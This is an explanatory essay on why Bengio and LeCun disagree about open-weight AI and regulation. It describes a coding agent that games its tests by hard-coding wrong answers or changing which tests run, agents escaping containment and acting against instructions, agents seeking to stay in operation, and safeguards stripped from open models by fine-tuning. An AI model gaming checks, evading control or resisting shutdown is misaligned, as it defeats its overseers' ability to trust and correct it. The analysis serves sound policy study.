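# Why Bengio and LeCun disagree about open AI models and regulation: technical beliefs, values and interests

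## The two policy positions and four possible explanations

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies nearly all of today's AI. Bengio and LeCun now give governments opposite advice about it. Bengio wants states to license the most capable AI systems and opposes the free release of the most dangerous ones. LeCun wants open systems that anyone can download, and he opposes limits on who may have them. Hinton shares Bengio's alarm, and Forlini (2026) observes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried.

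Bengio and LeCun both know the field too well for ignorance to explain their disagreement. It must come from differences in what they believe about controlling AI, how much risk they will accept, whom they trust with power, or who employs and funds them.

### The two men

LeCun became known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognise images. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to build its AI research laboratory and later became its chief AI scientist. Meta later published Llama, a family of language models that outsiders could download and build on, and LeCun fiercely defended this practice. He left at the end of 2025 because he thought Meta cared too much about short-term gains, according to *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he co-founded with about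 €1 billion of venture capital. AMI Labs works on world models, which learn how the world behaves so that a system can predict the results of its actions.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun credits Bengio's laboratory with getting the field to notice attention mechanisms, which modern language models depend on. CBS News calls Bengio the most cited scientist alive (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026). He turned to the dangers of AI in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific evidence review that 30 countries commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit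 that tries to build AI that is safe by design. The Korea Times reports that LawZero has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

### Open weights, misuse and loss of control

Training an AI model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called its weights, until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights has the model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests, fix faults, or shut it down. A company that releases open weights publishes them, and anyone can then download and modify the model (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Nobody can undo the release. Many people, including LeCun, call this "open source", though strictly that term covers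 more. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio placed open weights about midway between a fully closed model and one whose makers also share the training code and data.

Openness matters for safety mainly because users can remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are code that screens requests, which a user who runs the model on their own computer can delete. Others come from training, and a user can reverse them with a little more training, called fine-tuning.

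Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models in cyber skills by only four to seven months. If that lag holds, a hacking ability that only a few companies have in spring will be available to anyone with the right hardware by autumn or winter.

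Policy debates about frontier AI focus largely on two kinds of harm. Misuse occurs when a person uses AI to do harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or to get help with a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Open weights affect both. A criminal can remove the model's safeguards, and Bengio adds that someone who wanted to harm humanity could instruct a powerful enough model to pursue its own goals, with no company able to shut it down.

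### What Bengio wants

Bengio set out his policy most recently in a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three global threats. He said that no person, company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". He also argued that frontier AI should require a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do, and that its makers should have to carry liability insurance. He wants them to monitor and report every security incident, using a definition and reporting system shared between countries, and wants international agreements to back these rules. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists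 calling for international AI regulator* (BetaKit, 2026) reports that in October he joined more than 400 scientists in a letter asking for an international body to record cases in which AI escapes containment and eventually make them public.

The demand about training is the stronger one. Regulators usually judge a product when it reaches the market, but Bengio wants proof of safety before developers train a system, because he thinks it could escape or do damage while they are still building or testing it.

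He did not mention open weights in the speech, but if publishing weights counts as deployment, a developer would have to prove a frontier model safe before publishing it, even in the hands of people who will remove its safeguards. That test is much harder than the one for a closed model. In April, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model able to find thousands of unknown software flaws, to a small group of firms, Bengio had already told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, that open models could eventually pose an even greater danger than systems like Mythos. He called for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions.

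### What LeCun wants

LeCun gave his fullest recent statement in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He says people already ask AI assistants the questions they once took to libraries and primary sources, and he expects that they will soon get nearly everything they read through assistants in their glasses and phones. No AI system is unbiased, he argues, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies own those assistants, the companies' biases will shape what everybody knows. LeCun thinks this endangers democracy, human rights, and the variety of languages and cultures. He says people need many assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers, so he wants an open platform that any country, firm or university can adapt to its own public. He has helped start Project Tapestry, a collaborative effort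 to train such a platform.

LeCun said that the dangers cited to justify restricting access, cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes, are "very widely overstated". He compared limiting AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, calling it "medieval obscurantism". He said that banning open models would itself be extremely dangerous for democracy. He also thinks the market will settle the question in favor of open models, since open software already runs most of the internet's infrastructure and costs less.

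LeCun also objects to restrictions on closed models. When the United States barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's closed models that same month, he attacked the decision in the same terms at a Paris trade fair, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie. In November he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of playing up the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models. According to Faisal (2026) in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, Anthropic says it never sought a ban.

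### What the usual caricatures leave out

Bengio objects to the open release of powerful AI, but he doesn't oppose all open models. In an exchange VentureBeat recorded while LeCun was at Meta, Bengio likened releasing powerful AI openly to handing out dangerous weapons, and LeCun rejected the comparison. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio wrote that open release may "plausibly currently be more beneficial than detrimental to safety", since it lets academics study models that are still too weak to be catastrophic. He also grants that openness spreads power. His own group uses open models, and he co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), a paper on how to make them safer.

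His approval was conditional, and the condition may no longer hold. If open models trail by the four to seven months the British institute found, they would match the hacking skills of Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, between August and November of that year. By Bengio's own reasoning, the balance would then have tipped against open release, at least for cyberattacks. In 2024 he asked who should decide when that point has come, and answered that elected governments should, not company chiefs.

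LeCun supports some regulation. In 2021 he told AFP that he favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology" (The Star, 2021, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*). *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that at a festival in Cannes in February 2024 he saw no problem with rules for deployments and products but objected to rules aimed at research. In January 2026 he told a group of British parliamentarians, "Do not regulate research and development," but said "there needs to be regulation" where a deployed system may have a big effect on people's rights (CFA Institute, 2026, *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom*). In the interview with Manyika, he even allows that safety could justify a higher bar for publishing research, although secrecy then slows the work down.

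Bengio and LeCun agree that governments should regulate at least some finished products. They disagree about training, where Bengio wants proof of safety and LeCun wants the state to stay out, and about whether releasing weights falls on the research or the deployment side of LeCun's line. A laboratory that publishes weights is sharing research, but it is also making a working system available to anyone, which looks like the least reversible kind of deployment. LeCun's rule, as he states it, does not settle the question, and his remarks in Seoul in October 2026 do not help much. Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jets. Such fine-tuning is a reasonable safeguard on a closed model, but any competent user can reverse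 it on an open one. The comparison with jets also draws on aviation, one of the licensed industries that Bengio presents as an example to follow.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that the two men reason in much the same way but hold different technical beliefs. Bengio holds that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI behave as its developers intend. LeCun holds that present systems are not clever enough to escape human control and that the recent accidents came from poor engineering. When OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly built enclosures. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had acted "against instructions". But a technical belief alone does not determine a policy. Getting from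 "we cannot control it" to "license it" requires a further premise, such as that a regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

Bengio and LeCun could differ in risk tolerance. Even if they agreed on the facts, including the odds of disaster, they could disagree about whether the benefits are worth the risk. Bengio argues from the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty is a reason to hold back when harm could be grave and irreversible. LeCun asks whether humanity would be better off with AI or without it, a test by which large benefits can justify some risk.

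Views of power are harder to separate out, because both men fear its concentration. LeCun told British parliamentarians that the capture of information by a few companies is the biggest risk he sees in AI's future. Bengio lists concentrated power among his three threats, and when Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos, he objected that private individuals were deciding "the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". Bengio would give public institutions authority over the companies, while LeCun would spread the technology so widely that no one could control who has it. LeCun also suspects that rules on research would serve the largest firms, which can afford to comply.

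Institutional interests may also explain the disagreement. A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not it does. LeCun spent twelve years at a company that came to give models away, and Bengio runs a non-profit whose work on safe AI would matter more if the law demanded proof of safety. Both men have explained their opponents' views this way. LeCun told Axios (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that the heads of AI companies "have a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that those who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in the race. Since people in both camps have such stakes, showing that a stake biased someone's judgement requires more evidence than the stake itself.

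The explanations come apart when one thing in a man's situation changes and the others stay put.

| Explanation | If his beliefs about controlling AI change | If his employer or funding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical belief | His policy changes too | His policy stays the same |
| Risk tolerance | His policy changes only if the risk he sees crosses the level he will accept | His policy stays the same |
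| Views of power | His view of who should decide stays the same | His policy stays the same, unless the move changes whom he trusts |
| Institutional interest | His policy stays the same while his stake does | His policy moves towards the new stake |

Some changes of this kind have happened, though none is a clean test. LeCun moved from Meta to AMI Labs at the end of 2025. While at Meta, he had warned that rules for AI research would lead to "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would bend the rules to their own advantage, The Decoder reported in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Weeks after leaving, he gave the British parliamentarians the same warning in the same words. This is evidence against the idea that he merely spoke for Meta. It is weaker evidence against interests in general as an explanation, because AMI Labs also favours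 open source, so his interests may still favour openness.

Bengio became alarmed in 2023, then partly recovered his optimism. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his research pointed to a technical solution and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". Eight months later he asked the Security Council for licences. A simple version of the technical explanation predicts that his position would have softened. A more careful version is consistent with his firmness, because he could believe both that safe AI is possible and that the companies are not building it, and he said both in the speech. Risk tolerance would explain his firmness equally well, if the danger he still sees exceeds what he will accept.

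One explanation may fit LeCun and another Bengio, and several may apply to the same man. The explanations can also affect one another. Someone who already believes in open research will tend to join a laboratory that publishes, so his views will match his employer's interest even if the employer never influenced him. Interests can also shape beliefs through motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches a conclusion because he wants it to be true. He would then sincerely hold the resulting technical belief, and it would be very hard to distinguish from one he had reached on the evidence.

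## How far beliefs about controlling AI explain the split

An AI system is controllable if people can reliably make it do what they intend and stop it when they want to. If the split is technical, Bengio and LeCun would give governments much the same advice once they agreed on how controllable AI is, what it can do today, and how soon it will match people. To see how much those beliefs explain, it helps to write each man's argument as a chain of premises that ends in a policy. Neither has published his case in that form, so the chains below are reconstructed from what each has written and said, and put as strongly as those statements allow.

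### LeCun's argument

1. Language models cannot predict the consequences of actions, so they plan badly and will never reach human-level intelligence.
2. Human-level AI needs several new ideas. It will arrive gradually, and people will have time to correct faults along the way.
3. Engineers will build those later systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within constraints the systems cannot break.
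4. Today's models are too weak to escape human control, and they give criminals little help.
5. Open research and open models speed up progress and spread its benefits.
6. Governments should therefore leave research and the release of weights alone, and regulate particular uses.

LeCun has a low opinion of language models because of how they learn. Developers train a model to predict the next word of a text. He explained in the interview with Manyika that this works because the number of possible words is finite, so the model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun infers that language models never learn how the physical world behaves. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that LeCun pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that models can pass the bar exam and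 write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot.

LeCun wants world models to fill the gap. A system with a world model can plan, by which he means comparing actions by their predicted results before taking any of them. His proposed design, objective-driven AI, plans in a loop. Suppose a user gives a warehouse robot the objective of fully stacking a shelf. The system considers a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the result, and scores how close that result comes to the objective. It also checks the predicted steps against built-in constraints, such as never moving a crate over a person. It keeps searching for the sequence that scores best without breaking a constraint, and then carries it out.

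LeCun thinks this design is safer because it checks the constraints while the system runs. A language model refuses dangerous requests because developers trained it to refuse, and their examples cover a tiny part of what users might type. He concludes that nobody can ever guarantee the model's behaviour, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave at Davos. The warehouse robot would reject a path over a person's head even in a building unlike any in its training data, but only if its world model predicts the path correctly and the constraint matches what its author intended. LeCun accepts that a machine's morality will depend on how people define its goals and guardrails, The Decoder reports.

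Nobody has built such a system at anything near human level. The prototypes LeCun described at Davos learn from unlabelled video and can flag impossible events, such as a ball that stops in mid-air. His claim that engineers will be able to control advanced AI is therefore a prediction about how this design would work at that level.

His claim that progress will be gradual is also a forecast. According to Park, he argued in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances step by step in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over. But at Davos he said that the breakthroughs would come in obscure papers that nobody notices for five years, until someone shows how powerful they are. Even if such progress looked gradual in hindsight, it might seem quite sudden to regulators at the time.

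### Bengio's argument

1. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably behave as its developers intend.
2. Human-level AI may be only years away, and far more capable systems could follow soon afterwards.
3. Companies train AI agents to pursue goals, and a capable agent under pressure to reach a goal will find loopholes in the rules meant to keep it safe.
4. An agent that did this with superhuman ability could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.
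5. While that possibility remains open, developers should have to prove a system safe before they train or release it.
6. Governments should therefore license frontier AI, and nobody should publish the weights of a model that could do harm on a large scale.

On timing, Bengio wrote in 2024 that AI would need to match only the best AI researchers, not every human skill. A company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of one such model, multiplying its research workforce at once. LeCun said in Seoul that current AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. AI research consists largely of these two, so on Bengio's argument LeCun's exception covers the skills that matter most. LeCun can reply that the field still lacks the ideas that human-level AI needs, and that faster coding will not supply them.

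In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio bases the premise about goals on how companies train agents. The model first learns to imitate human writing, much of it by people pursuing goals. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts the network to make behaviour they judge good more likely. After training ends, the system still behaves as if rewards were coming. It may also pursue things nobody asked for, since staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal. Bengio notes that words like "seek" are shorthand and imply nothing about consciousness.

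### The loophole argument

Bengio argues that developers cannot fully specify which ways of reaching a goal are unacceptable, so they give the system a main goal G and an approximate safety rule S in ordinary language. This works when G is easy to reach without breaking S on any reading of it. When G is hard to reach that way, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, as a team of lawyers looks for the most profitable course that the letter of the law permits. A good enough search will find readings of S that its author never intended.

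Suppose a company gives a coding agent a payroll program that fails 3 of its 200 automatic tests. G is for all 200 tests to pass by midnight. S is the instruction "Do not edit or delete any test." The purpose of S is to have the agent repair the program without changing the tests that show whether it works.

If the three faults are simple, the agent repairs them and obeys S in letter and spirit. But if the three tests contain wrong figures, a correct program would fail them, and the agent cannot reach G honestly. It can still add a few lines that recognise those three cases and return the wrong figures. All 200 tests then pass without anyone changing them, but the program contains code whose only purpose is to fool its checkers. If the company adds a ban on special code for test cases, the agent can change the settings that decide which tests run, because each new clause in S closes only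 a loophole that somebody has already noticed.

The wording of a rule almost always permits some plans that its author would reject. When a goal is easy, many acceptable plans can achieve it, so these loopholes do no harm. As the goal gets harder, fewer acceptable plans work, until the only plans that work are ones the author would reject. A weak agent then fails, but a stronger one searches more widely and succeeds by cheating. This is why Bengio warned in September that such misbehaviour could become more severe as AI grows more capable, unless developers change how they train it.

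Research on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing the task behind it, supports the argument. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that reward hacking grows as developers optimise harder for an imperfect measure. It also describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues that closely resembles the payroll case. The benchmark gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass every test only by violating the specification.

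The argument also applies to LeCun's design. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) traces reward hacking to optimisation against a signal that represents the task badly, and argues that it can arise when developers update a model's weights, select among its outputs or keep revising a prompt. Objective-driven AI selects among possible plans every time it acts. Its objective is a G and its constraints are an S. A world model would help it predict that a plan will harm someone, but it would reject the plan only if a constraint covered that kind of harm.

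The loophole argument shows that designers should expect loopholes, but it does not show that they can never close enough of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends better evaluators, limits on which behaviours a system may use, and separate evidence of whether it did the task. LeCun's comparison with jets suggests the same attitude, since aircraft became safe over decades as engineers studied failures and corrected designs. Bengio doubts that people would get many attempts at controlling a system cleverer than the best legal team. Their disagreement about control is therefore partly about how many mistakes humanity can safely make while it learns.

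### Scientist AI

Bengio's own proposed solution is to build a system that has no G, called Scientist AI. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it would answer or predict without goals or actions of its own. Its central model, the Predictor, would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the Predictor honest.

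They would first label the training data to distinguish "this person claimed X" from "X". The Predictor would then treat a plea or a lie in its data as a fact about the person who made it, to be explained rather than copied. They would also train it only to account for a fixed body of data, and never reward it for what happens after somebody acts on a prediction. A forecaster paid by results might shade a forecast to bring about a better-paid outcome, but the Predictor's training would not reward it for doing so.

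A guardrail in separate software then allows or blocks each answer or action. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is both if the system goes ahead and if it does nothing, and blocks the step when the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose the harm has a 1-in-10,000 chance if the system does not answer and a 1-in-100 chance if it does. The odds rise about 101-fold, a difference in log-odds of about 4.6, so the guardrail would withhold the answer if its threshold were below 4.6.

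Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous with this guardrail in place. To cause a major disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in the training makes those few more likely to emerge.

Their proof covers less than Bengio's policy would need. They state what data labelling must achieve but have no finished method for it. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which leaves an opening for loopholes. If an ordinary agent proposed thousands of plans and carried out one that the guardrail let through, its search would tend to pick out plans whose danger the Predictor had missed, even if the Predictor were perfectly honest.

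Bengio's and LeCun's AI designs are more alike than their policy positions. Both have a learned world model that makes predictions and a layer of explicit rules that uses those predictions to reject dangerous actions. But LeCun gives the whole system an objective and has it search for a plan, while Bengio keeps objectives out of his predictive model, the Predictor, and puts any goal-seeking into separate code that people can inspect.

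### Bengio's change of mind in 2023

The best evidence that technical beliefs drive these policy positions is that when one of Bengio's beliefs changed, one of his positions changed with it. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on with his work because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He already favoured some regulation, including rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but he did not ask whether some code should not be released publicly.

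When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by what it could do. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He had also spent more than two years on a method for giving neural networks the deliberate reasoning he believed they lacked, and he realised that his method might close that gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. That spring he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

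Bengio had known the argument about control for about four years by then, but it persuaded him only when he came to expect advanced AI sooner. This roughly fits the technical explanation. The evidence is limited because it is his own account and other things changed at about the same time. He came to see how cheaply someone could fine-tune a harmless model for malicious ends or turn a chatbot into an agent. He also began reading more about AI safety, and only then concluded that nobody knows how to make an agent controllable. These are also technical beliefs, so they support a broader version of the explanation. But he also writes about his fear for his young grandson, and in an open letter to the staff of AI companies in October 2026, Bengio (2026) blamed motivated reasoning for the years he had set the danger aside.

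Bengio has described his difference with LeCun in similar terms. Owen's *AI's existential risks* reports from a 2024 interview that Bengio thought people were overplaying the division among scientists. In Bengio's view, he and LeCun agreed that the risk was possible but differed about its timing and about whether industry could contain it. But LeCun has since called existential scenarios "BS" at Davos, and in October he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He may still grant that this is possible in principle, but he does not treat it as a reason for policy.

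Bengio and LeCun now disagree less about when human-level AI will arrive. Bengio's range, counted from 2023, runs from 2028 to 2043. In January 2026, according to Stellar Moments, LeCun put human-level AI within ten years, or by about 2036, near the middle of Bengio's range. He sounded more cautious in an April lecture at Brown University, where he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path, and that the problem was almost certainly harder than researchers think (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Even so, if LeCun expects human-level AI by the mid-2030s, he can't dismiss it as a problem for another century. If timing were the main cause of the split, the two men's policy positions should have moved closer together, but they haven't.

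Timing could also matter because Bengio plans for the early end of his range. He argued in 2024 that legislation and treaties take years, so governments have to start before they know the date. A critic can accept his whole range and still prefer to wait. The two men's disagreement now more likely comes from their beliefs about whether AI can be controlled, or about what governments should do while that question remains open.

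### Two kinds of distrust

LeCun and Bengio sound alike on the agents that companies sell today. LeCun said at Davos that agentic systems built on language models are "a recipe for disaster", as quoted by Stellar Moments. Kahn reports that at another Davos event, LeCun said he could not imagine building agentic systems that cannot predict the consequences of their actions. He repeated the point at Brown University, saying that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". Bengio calls autonomous agents the central threat, according to The Korea Times.

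Bengio and LeCun both believe that nobody should trust a language-model agent with anything important, but they favor opposite policies. Bengio wants states to stop companies from training dangerous agents, while LeCun wants researchers to abandon language-model agents for a better design, without state interference. The shared belief cannot by itself explain either policy.

LeCun and Bengio disagree partly because they distrust these agents for different reasons. LeCun expects an agent to blunder because it cannot foresee what its actions will do, so he wants agents to plan better and is working on this at AMI Labs. Bengio expects an agent to pursue its goal too effectively, so he would expect better planning to make it better at finding loopholes. In 2024 he wrote that the missing breakthrough might be to combine the knowledge and language of GPT-4 with the planning ability of AlphaGo,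 the program that mastered the board game Go. LeCun is also trying to combine broad knowledge with planning, though he wants his systems to learn from video and not from text alone. If AMI Labs succeeds, LeCun will think AI has become safer, while Bengio will think it has become more dangerous unless the constraints prove sound.

LeCun's distrust of language models also weakens the link between his technical beliefs and his policy on open weights. He believes that future systems will be controllable because they will have an objective-driven design that today's lack. The models people now download, such as Llama and its Chinese successors, are language models, and he says that nobody can guarantee how those behave. His confidence in future systems therefore does not support releasing current ones. To defend releasing them, he argues that they are too weak to escape control and that others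 exaggerate how much they help criminals.

Those claims are also technical, so technical beliefs still help explain the split, but these beliefs are about what AI can do rather than whether it can be controlled. They are also easier to test than a forecast about unbuilt machines. LeCun's point about robots and self-driving cars is little evidence of what a model can do to other people's software, because a model that is helpless in a kitchen can be very capable on a computer network, where everything it needs to handle is text or code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July completed a complicated attack, whoever was to blame for the failure to contain them.

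### Why a controllable model can still be unsafe to release

If LeCun's research succeeded completely, and an objective-driven system always did what its operator asked, loss of control would be a much smaller worry. Misuse would not, because the operator is whoever holds the weights, and the system would obey a criminal as reliably as anyone else.

The constraints would not stop the criminal either. In LeCun's design they operate while the system runs, and a user who runs it on their own computer controls how it runs. Removing an explicit constraint might take only deleting a line of code, whereas removing a language model's trained refusals takes some fine-tuning. Making the constraints explicit helps an honest operator control objective-driven AI, but it could also make the system easier to misuse. A developer might try to build the constraints into the weights so that removing them would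 ruin the model, but the sources describing LeCun's plan contain no method for doing this.

LeCun tends to treat controllability and safe release as one question. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes a January interview in which he said he had never believed that AI was "intrinsically dangerous" or that it was wrong to give it to everybody. But someone could agree that AI isn't intrinsically dangerous and still think it wrong to give it to everybody. A smallpox sample has no aims of its own, for example, yet hardly anyone would want every household to have one. LeCun also told Manyika that people will remain the boss of AI systems cleverer than themselves. That addresses whether people can control AI, but a policy on open weights also has to deal with the harm some people will want to do with the systems they control.

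Bengio's design has the same limitation. The guardrail belongs to the software around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, where the surrounding layer asks the Predictor about likely harms and compares the answer with set thresholds before it permits the step. If LawZero published the Predictor's weights, anyone could write a different layer. It would take four steps to build an agent:

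1. Give another model a goal and have it propose a hundred possible actions.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability and ignore any harm to others.
4. Tell the Predictor what happened, and repeat.

This procedure doesn't require the Predictor to lie or have goals. Its honesty makes the resulting agent more effective, because accurate forecasts help attackers too. A user with harmful aims could also skip the agent and ask the Predictor whether a particular recipe would work.

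Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and they exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument. Bengio intends the Predictor to be used in agents, with the guardrail in place. In his 2025 talk he presented non-agentic AI as a step towards safe agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original Scientist AI proposal, lists helping to build even smarter AI more safely among the main uses. An open release would also help people who want to build smarter AI but do not care about safety.

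Solving the control problem would remove one of Bengio's reasons for restricting open weights, but not the others. He seems to agree, since he wrote in 2024 that even if someone discovered how to control superhuman AI, the world would still lack institutions to stop people from abusing it. When he asked the Security Council for licences, he also expressed confidence that people can solve the control problem. Beliefs about whether AI can be controlled bear most directly on whether the state should supervise training. The decision to release weights depends more on what people would do with a model that obeys them, and on whether others could stop them.

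### Would good AIs defeat bad ones?

One response to the misuse problem is that openness also helps defenders. According to this argument, if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people than bad. Bengio discussed the argument in 2024 and attributed it only to "some". LeCun can defend openness without it, because he thinks models give attackers little help. If that help grew, he would need this argument or a similar one.

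Bengio replies first that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI, since the loophole argument applies to good people's systems too. His second reply is that the outcome depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders when both have it, so outnumbering the other side does not guarantee a win. An attacker can choose the kind of attack that defenders find hardest to answer. Bengio's main example is a biological weapon, which someone could develop in secret and release all at once, while defenders would start looking for a cure only after people had fallen ill. He adds that human attackers hesitate to use such weapons because a pathogen may infect its makers, but an AI trying to eliminate humanity would not have that reason to hesitate.

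Some invented figures show why a majority of good AIs might not be enough. Suppose 10,000 people with harmful aims hold a capable model, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 63%. A billion well-meaning users lower this figure only if their AIs make each attack less likely to succeed. If those AIs cut each attacker's chance by 90%, the yearly figure falls to about 10%, which is still alarming.

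Defenders can reduce the odds of harm more in some fields than in others. LeCun's case is strongest in software, where defenders can use the same model to look for flaws first, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. But many users install fixes late or never, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Defenders against a pathogen have to detect it, then find a treatment, manufacture it, and deliver it to a great many people. But a biological attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, so a model's help may matter less than Bengio fears. Neither man can show from one favourable example whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in general.

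Bengio admits that people can also misuse closed models, for instance by wording requests to get past the safeguards. But he argues that attackers find weaknesses more easily when they have a model's weights, and that its developer cannot fix the copies already released. Dario Amodei made a similar point to the US Congress in 2023. Faisal reports that in November 2026 LeCun replied to a video of that testimony by accusing Amodei of playing up the dangers. The accusation may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can recall published weights.

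### The premises each argument still needs

Either Bengio or LeCun could be right about how controllable AI is and still be wrong about what governments should do, because each man's argument also needs further claims that connect his technical belief to a policy.

| Question | What LeCun's policy needs | What Bengio's policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be time to react? | Warning signs appear early enough for engineers and lawmakers to act | Serious danger could arrive before lawmakers who wait for it can respond |
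| Will developers build in safeguards? | Enough of them do so without a law on research | Too many of them cut corners unless the law stops them |
| When can a regulator step in? | Rules on particular uses prevent the worst harm, even after a developer publishes weights | Independent experts can tell a safe system from an unsafe one before training |
| Who gains more from open weights? | Defenders gain at least as much as attackers, or attackers gain little | Attackers gain more, at least in the most dangerous fields |
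| Would restrictions work? | They would hamper honest users more than determined attackers | They would cover every important developer and keep weights from thieves |
| Are they worth the cost? | They would cost more in knowledge and freedom than they save | Avoiding a catastrophe justifies slower progress |

LeCun's third premise is that engineers *will* build constraints into future systems, but his technical argument shows at most that they *could*. Bengio objected in 2024 that companies may prefer profit to safety, and cited fossil fuels and thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects before regulators tightened their rules. LeCun's own comments give this objection some support. He blames the Hugging Face attack on badly built enclosures, and he told Forlini that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. If wealthy firms neglect precautions that LeCun regards as basic,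 he needs a reason to expect them to build the right constraints into far more powerful systems.

The weakest part of Bengio's case is the requirement that developers demonstrate to experts that a system is safe to train. He also says that nobody knows how to make highly capable AI behave as intended. If that is true, no developer of such a system could meet the requirement at present, so the licence would in effect ban the most capable agents until the science improves. He may well accept this, since it would steer companies towards designs like his own. But the licence would then be much stricter than those for aircraft makers, who have accepted methods for showing that an aircraft is safe. In 2024 he suggested that regulators could rely on competing non-profit organisations to invent better tests, but the licence could not distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one until those tests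 existed.

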